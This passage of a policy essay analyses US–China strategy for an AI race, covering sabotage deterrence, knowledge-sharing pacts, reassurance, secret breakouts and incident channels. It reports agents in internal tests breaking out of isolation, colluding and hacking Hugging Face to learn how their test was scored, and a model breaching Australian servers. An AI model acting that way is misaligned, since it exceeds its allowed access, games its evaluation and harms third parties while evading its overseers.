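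A promise to share the prize would also help. If the second-place state were sure of getting about 43% of it, the first-place state would wait to deploy until doing so was worthwhile for the two of them together.

### Offering the lagging power a share

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models a pact in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard stops racing. Each state has a stock of AI knowledge and can fund more research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both. At a point neither can foresee, a discovery brings transformative AI, which benefits the state that made the discovery and hurts the other. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so its lead stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes for good.

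Sharing knowledge would work better than paying the laggard not to race, because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. A laggard that received a single large payment could take it and go on racing. With regular payments, the leader would stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to compete, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse.

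If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a laggard far enough behind stops researching even without a pact. If they bring more, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and the leader may offer a pact only if the laggard is close enough to worry it. In one example with high stakes, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the pact because it still hopes to win. If it is two behind, both sides accept. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses.

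The pact can survive imperfect monitoring because large-scale cheating would require hiring and equipment that the leader could probably see. The chance to cheat a little might even help, since it makes the laggard more willing to sign.

The pact is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states help others with civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to seek weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to this restraint. The treaty is a weak precedent for a deal with China because it let the Soviet Union and China keep the bombs they already had, and so did not require America's main rivals to accept permanent inferiority.

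This pact would suit the leading power better than deterrence, because it would still get transformative AI first. A lagging power that can sabotage its rival is in a stronger position than the laggard in the model, which can only race or stop. In the payoff model's baseline, the lagging power attacks if it knows its rival is racing, unless living under a dominant rival would be worth more than about 31 points to it. If the leading power could hand over that much of its 100 points, it would keep about 68, which is more than the 60 it gets by holding back. The lagging power would prefer the status quo, but once a race was under way it would have no reason to refuse the pact.

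These calculations assume that the rival gains every point the leading power gives up, and that the leading power keeps making concessions after it has won. But in Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader stops sharing when it reaches transformative AI, because it no longer fears a race.

### Reassurance by the leading power

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States might credibly promise to respect a rival's independence, and finds two problems with most of the usual methods. A penalty for breaking the promise that seems large now could be trivial to a state that has become far richer and stronger. And even if the present government is sincere, a later one may not be, or the same officials may change their minds once they have overwhelming power.

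Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help much, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid a preventive attack. It also has more to gain by avoiding one, since it plans to exploit its victory. A promise not to exploit victory is more credible if breaking it would harm the state that made it. Breaking it could damage the country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

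One speculative alternative is to hold American assets hostage. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy them. Suppose dominance were worth 80 points to the United States if it left China's sovereignty alone and 100 if it didn't. To deter an attack, the chips would have to be worth more than 20 points, even after superintelligence had made chips easier to replace. The United States might also take them back by force, although it would have to deal with the host and China at the same time.

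The strongest assurance would be to make domination impossible. Developers could train models to refuse any request that would violate another country's sovereignty, and engineers could design weapons that fire only in response to an attack. But users often get models to do what their developers have forbidden. China would also need to be sure that no unrestricted model existed in secret. Even a model that followed its restrictions might help invent something harmless that the armed forces later turned into a weapon.

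The United States may not need to reassure China completely. China might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would abuse it. China might also expect to catch up later, so the promise would only have to hold until then. In the payoff model, the lagging power stops attacking once it sees a better than 52% chance of being left alone, so several weak measures together might be enough.

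If reassurance worked, the leading power could build superintelligence without facing an attack. Dominance that spares the rival is worth 80 points to the leading power, 20 more than holding back. Reassurance, unlike hardening laboratories, would not usually give China a reason to strike early. One exception is new rules for overseeing secret AI weapons, which might reassure China about how the United States would use them but would also be a sign that such weapons were on the way.

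### Breaking out in secret

The leading power could instead race in secret and try to finish before its rival notices. In the payoff model, this is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below about 59%. At a 40% chance of detection, a secret race is worth about 73 points.

That assumes a hidden project is as likely to succeed as an open one. Suppose secrecy keeps the project so small and isolated that it has only an even chance of reaching superintelligence, even if nobody interferes. The secret race is then worth about 58 points, slightly less than holding back, before counting the project's cost.

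An American breakout could instead use data centres that China already knows about, since outside observation doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. This option is much more tempting to the leading power than a secret bunker because the project could stay large.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also proposes a policy for the United States that would work without trying to change the pace of AI development. The country would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets ahead. A leading power that could cope with coming second would have less to fear from a pause. But if resilience also reduced the damage from sabotage, it would weaken the threat of sabotage that made the pause worthwhile.

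### Companies and governments

Every model so far treats a country as a single decision-maker. But in the United States, private companies build the most advanced AI, and the government would have to deal with any war over it.

A company that won the race would make a lot of money but would not gain the government's military or diplomatic advantages. Suppose it still valued success and the status quo as the government does in the baseline, but bore only half the damage from an attack. It would then expect to gain 17.6 points and lose 16 by racing, so it would race when the government would hold back. The government could change this by making the company pay for the risk it created or by forbidding the race.

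*Demonstrating Restraint* gives several reasons why a rival may not care whether a company or the government owns an AI laboratory. The US government can buy what a company develops, and it has awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may also work more closely with companies as their systems become more powerful. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. China might therefore attack over a project that the US government didn't order or control.

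In late 2026, leading US AI companies were publicly more willing to slow down than the US government was. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support a coordinated slowdown, while Trump and his allies call the concerns behind it overblown or self-serving.

The companies may support a slowdown because they face a coordination game. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors, but if they all slow down together, each keeps roughly its present position. Their statements are therefore weak evidence that any of them would stop alone. A government that worries mainly about China would see even a joint slowdown by these companies as unilateral unless China joined.

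Trump gave that reason in a "60 Minutes" interview in November. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. In the suicide-region model, this assumption makes the catastrophe cancel out. He said he didn't mind guardrails and would work on them with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. But he opposed any regulation that would leave the United States in "a deep second position". In September he had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

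Trump was firmer at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" of superintelligence. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) instead quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", a position that would leave more room for American rules. Both reports also quote him as saying the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

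These remarks suggest that the government values winning highly and coming second little, expects China to race regardless, and sees only a small chance of catastrophe. With those estimates, racing is the natural choice unless an attack on American AI projects would be very damaging, and none of the remarks mentions such an attack. Trump seems to have been comparing winning with losing to China, rather than comparing an unopposed race with one under threat of sabotage. He may also have been bargaining, since he was about to meet Xi Jinping that day and had good reason not to reveal what restraint he might accept.

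His administration was meanwhile trying to protect the American lead. Business Standard reports that a new rule, intended to restrict China's use of advanced chips abroad, requires data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences. If such controls worked, China would catch up more slowly during a pause, so the United States could show restraint and lose less of its lead. The controls could also convince Beijing that Washington meant to keep it behind permanently.

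Xi has responded by calling for cooperation. The Daily Jagran quotes him as saying in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he has offered to help developing countries build their own systems. This is a bid for influence over how the world uses AI. It doesn't threaten American projects, so it gives Washington no reason to consider the damage an attack could do when it decides whether to race.

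## What this means for strategic stability

If deterrence ever took hold, it would last only while the leading power chose not to race and the lagging power chose not to attack. Strategic stability therefore has two parts: race stability (no strong incentive to build faster in peacetime) and crisis stability (no strong incentive to strike first).

During the Cold War, missiles that could survive a first strike helped reduce both the incentive to race for more weapons and the incentive to attack first. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), these two kinds of stability conflict. When rivals can see and wreck each other's AI projects, they have less reason to race but more reason to attack first. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, because MAIM depends on both sides staying ready to launch a first strike.

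The advantage of going first is greatest if the attack also weakens the victim's ability to respond. Missiles and human hackers would survive the loss of a data centre, but if a state's best hacking tools ran on the same chips as its AI research, it could lose both at once. In the payoff model, sabotage isn't worthwhile if it has less than a one in three chance of working. A first attack that cut the victim's chance of successful sabotage from 70% to 30% would therefore leave it with no reason to respond in kind, which would give each side a reason to go first.

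Mazarr adds that a state could block the attack with a superintelligence if it completed one in time. Each government would therefore search its rival's programme for signs that its own last chance to attack was near. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should normally be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explained why they sometimes can't, even if neither is mistaken about the other. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise afterwards, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

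Superintelligence would be an extreme case because it could shift power so much. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and describes it as especially plausible if a state will not or cannot commit in advance to not dominating its adversaries.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the status quo is worth 3 points a year to each side. In the baseline, attacking a known race is worth 22 points to the lagging power. If the leading power will become dominant within a year, the lagging power can expect nothing after that. The most the leading power could offer it to stay peaceful is both sides' points for that year, 6 in total. The lagging power therefore attacks, even though the attack harms both sides.

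Now suppose that the value of attacking falls evenly from 22 points to zero over four years. The lagging power loses only 5.5 points by waiting a year, and the leading power can offset that loss with a concession from the 6 points available. The leading power can make such a concession each year until an attack is pointless, and recover what it conceded once it is dominant. If the value fell to zero in three years, the lagging power would lose about 7.3 points a year by waiting, and no concession would be large enough.

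The risk of war therefore depends partly on how fast AI advances. If superintelligence emerges through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, the leading power can offer its rival something useful at each step, such as chips, inspection rights or access to models. If automated research compresses those steps into a few months, as Hendrycks and his colleagues fear, there may be no time for these bargains.

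Powell's argument applies even when nobody chose the shift in power, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro pointed out that most large, rapid shifts come from decisions to invest in arms, and that a rival may be able to deter those decisions. In their theory, preventive war becomes a risk mainly when the rival can't reliably see the investment.

They also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that isn't arming. An attack that is almost sure to work can be tempting even on weak evidence. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Washington could be confident of defeating the Iraqi army but couldn't be sure what Iraq was building, and Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons programme. By the same logic, better tools for sabotage would strengthen deterrence but could also lead to more attacks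 on developers who weren't racing.

Both theories could apply to AI. A crash programme is a government decision, and a rival that could see the programme might deter that decision. But superintelligence might also come from a long series of ordinary product releases by private companies, without any official deciding to race. Threatening the government would then work only if it was willing to restrain its companies. Until it restrained them, the lagging power would face the kind of growing gap that Powell describes.

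Neither theory implies that war between the United States and China is likely. Both predict an attack only if losing power would be worse than fighting, and in the payoff model even a small chance of nuclear war makes fighting the worse option. The commitment problem is more likely to lead to covert sabotage, which a frightened government might consider safe enough to try.

### Why the balance may be temporary

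Even a stable balance might not last, because it depends on how developers currently build AI. Better algorithms make projects easier to hide, and better cyberdefence could leave the lagging power with only the threat of physical attack, as *Against racing to AGI* warns.

These changes reinforce each other. With the baseline payoffs, the leading power holds back as long as d × (1 + s) is at least 1, where d is the chance of detection and s is the chance that an attack works. That product starts at 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36. If both chances fell by 5 percentage points a year, deterrence would fail after about three years. If only the chance of detection fell, deterrence would last a little over four years. Nobody knows the real rates, and the two governments might estimate them differently. The leading power might decide that its software was secure and begin to race. If it was right, the lagging power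 would have to choose between giving in and firing missiles.

The expected decline of sabotage would affect both governments long before it was complete. A leading power that expected sabotage to stop working could hold back now and race later, while a lagging power that expected the same would have a reason to attack soon. A half-built defence creates similar pressure, but a government can stop building a defence, whereas it can't stop researchers around the world from finding better algorithms.

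However, cyberdefence may not improve as much as this argument assumes. Yang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Preventing an AI World War*, published in Lianhe Zaobao, that attackers have such an advantage in cyber conflict that even the country with the best AI models will remain exposed. They think this shared vulnerability gives both governments a strong incentive to spare each other's financial networks, communications and power grids. If they are right, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder will remain available for longer. But an agreement to spare power grids would conflict with MAIM, because cutting off the electricity is one of the simplest ways to stop a data centre.

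### How a threat can speed up secret work

A rival can sabotage only the work it can find, so the threat of sabotage gives the leading power a reason to hide its research as well as a reason to stop. In the payoff model, a secret race with a 40% chance of detection is worth about 73 points, compared with 60 for holding back and about 46 for an open race. If the lagging power threatened to do 60 points of damage instead of 40, the open race would be worth only about 30 points, but the secret race would still be worth about 65. The harsher threat would therefore increase the advantage of secrecy without stopping the race. To deter the secret race, the threatened damage would have to reach 72 points.

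A government running a secret project also has a reason to hurry. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of discovering the project each month. Over two years, the chance of discovery is about 71%, which is enough to deter the leading power if a hidden project has the same prospects as an open one. Over one year, it is only about 46%, which is not enough. A government that would reject a careful two-year project might therefore approve a rushed one-year project. Cutting safety testing would be an obvious way to save time, so the threat could make a loss of control more likely, which is one of the outcomes the lagging power most wants to prevent.

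Secrecy would also make restraint harder to recognise. If activity at a large American data centre dropped, Chinese analysts would have to work out whether its owner had stopped the work or moved it. A leading power that had stopped would need inspections to prove it, including inspections of any other sites its rival suspected.

### Accidents that look like sabotage

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests in 2026.

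One of the victims was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how their test was scored. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, at least four days after Hugging Face learned of the attack.

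A Chinese laboratory in the same position would have had good reason to suspect a state, because its investigators would have seen hundreds of intruders working together from American computers. An AI agent can exploit the same flaws as a military hacker, and the traces it leaves may not reveal whether anyone ordered the attack. If Beijing had asked for an explanation, Washington could have truthfully denied ordering the attack but could not have said who was behind it. The real explanation, that a test had gone wrong, would have sounded like an excuse when it came, because a government caught committing sabotage might say the same thing.

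In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert discusses an OpenAI model that hacked into Australian government servers. The breach happened in June and became public during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. In Alpert's view, it raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems taking hostile action without a political decision. Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect that Washington was behind the breach. Beijing would be more likely to suspect an American attack if its own servers were hacked.

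If break-ins by stray AI agents become common, saboteurs will find it easier to pass off their own work as an accident. Yang and Zhang suggest that repeated incidents might teach both governments restraint, but that the ambiguity might also provoke retaliation or give cover to an attacker.

Developers could also mistake their own failures for sabotage. Suppose a laboratory has 20 serious, unexplained failures a year and a rival caused one of them. If the laboratory blamed the rival for all 20, it would be wrong about 19. Supporters of MAIM want states to describe their escalation ladders to each other, but a laboratory that had just heard such a warning might be quicker to see an ordinary failure as the first attack.

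### The false alarm over a Chinese ship

AI can also mislead the government that uses it. CNN reported that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report produced using AI falsely claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

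According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard official intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it.

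This account comes from four people CNN did not name. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which supplied the underlying intelligence, did not respond to requests for comment. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing CNN, says that the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked inspectors general to investigate.

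Biddle goes further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. Boarding the ship might have caused a grave crisis, but both governments would have had to make several more bad decisions before the crisis became a nuclear war.

Intelligence about a Chinese AI project could go wrong in the same way, though this alarm did not concern one. Analysts would again combine intercepted messages with public records and might not know which details the chatbot had invented. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that one source knew of similar errors elsewhere in American intelligence. Officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to work faster, and that no single set of guidelines governed its use.

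In the payoff model, deterrence fails if false alarms occur more than 36% of the time when the leading power is holding back. One known mistake isn't enough to tell whether the real rate is anywhere near that level. The officials who stopped the operation had a natural opportunity to check the report before sending people onto a ship, but a cyber unit that had already planted malware in a foreign data centre might need only one order to activate it.

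### The US–China incident channel

The two governments have taken a first step towards handling such incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi. China's statement the next day used the broader name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

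Such a channel has a Cold War precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI channel would be harder to use, because a government generally knows where its nuclear weapons are but may not know what a company's AI agents are doing. In the Hugging Face case, Washington could not have warned anyone until OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. The speed of any warning would therefore depend on how quickly companies found such accidents and reported them to their governments.

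A government would also need evidence for its explanation. It could share the agent's logs, which might show that the agent was pursuing a test score and not military orders. But the logs might also reveal how the company trained and tested its model, and a suspicious rival could claim they were forged.

Yang and Zhang point to a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. The two countries also set up ways to share information and help with investigations. Recorded attacks by groups in China then fell sharply, but the fall had begun before the agreement and may partly reflect a reorganisation of China's military and cyber agencies. So the case is only weak evidence that such promises change behaviour.

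Washington could use a reliable communication channel to convince Beijing that an intrusion was an accident. But the channel would not solve the commitment problem, because it could not bind a future American government that had gained a decisive advantage.

### Alternatives to mutual sabotage

Researchers have proposed other ways to keep the peace while AI advances, including Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium and Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout, a strategy for getting through the transition without disaster whoever is ahead. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether a faster race would help. A more ambitious idea is to share the means of deterrence among several states. These proposals differ most in what the leading power is expected to do.

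| Approach | How it would keep the peace | What it assumes about the leading power |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Rivals sabotage any bid for dominance | It will leave its projects open to sabotage |
| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | Both sides promise not to attack and make themselves harder to hurt | It can avoid falling decisively behind, and its rival will find its assurances credible |
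| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Resilience and countermeasures make AI-enabled aggression unrewarding | It could withstand a rival's advances even if it came second |
| Fast, visible development (Kreps) | Governments spend less time guessing what their rivals can do | It will let rivals follow its progress |
| Shared deterrence | Several states can detect and stop a dangerous project | It will accept outside control over most of its compute |

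Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would back this with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and restraint in using its new capabilities. But the most important part of his proposal is resilience, including protecting critical infrastructure, preparing the public for disruption and keeping the ability to retaliate by many means. He expects the main danger to be a build-up of separate threats, such as AI-assisted terrorism and systems that escape control. The break-ins of 2026 are the kind of event he had in mind.

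The proposal fits a world in which power shifts slowly. If power shifts fast, an American promise not to bomb China's data centres would address the wrong fear, because China might believe the promise and still expect an American superintelligence to dominate it. Mazarr would also have the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, which a worried rival might see as preparation for a breakout.

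AGI Rideout also relies on resilience, but it doesn't require the United States to stay ahead. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and they want to keep as many options as possible open for future leaders. The strategy would fail if the first superintelligence could disarm every other state.

Officials' beliefs about how large and lasting an AI lead would be could shape their decisions in a crisis. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered how the United States should respond if China reached human-level AI first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's progress. Participants' views of how much the first country would gain also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but endanger stability.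 They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. An exercise can't show what leaders would do in a real crisis, but this one suggests that a mistaken belief in a lasting advantage could itself be dangerous.

Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, thinks the danger is greatest before human-level AI arrives, while governments must guess at their rivals' abilities and intentions. She compares this period to 1945–1962, when the superpowers' deep uncertainty about each other contributed to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster AI development would shorten the dangerous period, provided rivals could track progress through published test results and estimates of computing power. She also expects advanced AI to help governments simulate crises and predict how a rival will interpret their actions.

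A shorter period of danger can carry as much total risk as a longer one. If the chance of war is 2% a year for ten years, the total risk is about 18%. If faster development cuts the period to two years but raises the yearly risk to 10%, the total is about 19%. Visibility would reduce mistakes about whether a rival was racing, but it might also make a lagging power more willing to attack if it could see that it was about to lose.

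Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same volume, considers speed a danger because competition encourages developers to cut corners. Developers once held some models back for months before release, but by 2025 the external testing they described often lasted only days or weeks. Kreps assumed that fully general AI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that AI would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, most of the long uncertain period that worries Kreps will never happen, and going faster would gain little.

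Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in that volume, propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as distinctive hardware, to make military AI recognisable. Companies would have a commercial reason to join because members could charge governments higher prices and keep access to valuable markets. The standards could reduce confusion about weapons, but they would not reveal whether a civilian laboratory was automating its own research to race.

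To share deterrence more fully, states would concentrate most advanced chips in a few monitored sites under an international body. A vote by perhaps 30% of the member states could switch off a dangerous project. Individual states would also keep the ability to strike the sites, which would be far from cities. A low voting threshold would stop a few powerful members from protecting one another, but it could also produce many false alarms.

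Suppose ten members each have an 80% chance of detecting a real violation and a 20% chance of a false alarm, and judge independently. If three votes are enough to stop work, the group almost always stops a real violation, but it also stops innocent work about 32% of the time, more often than one member acting alone would. Requiring six votes would still stop about 97% of real violations, and would stop innocent work less than 1% of the time. Requiring more votes would help much less if the members all relied on the same faulty intelligence.

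A mistaken shutdown would at least do less harm than a missile strike, because the owner could turn the chips back on. The greater obstacle is that the leading power would have to let other states switch off its main advantage. Smaller states could start a coalition without the United States or China, but it would control too few of the world's chips to stop a race between the two.
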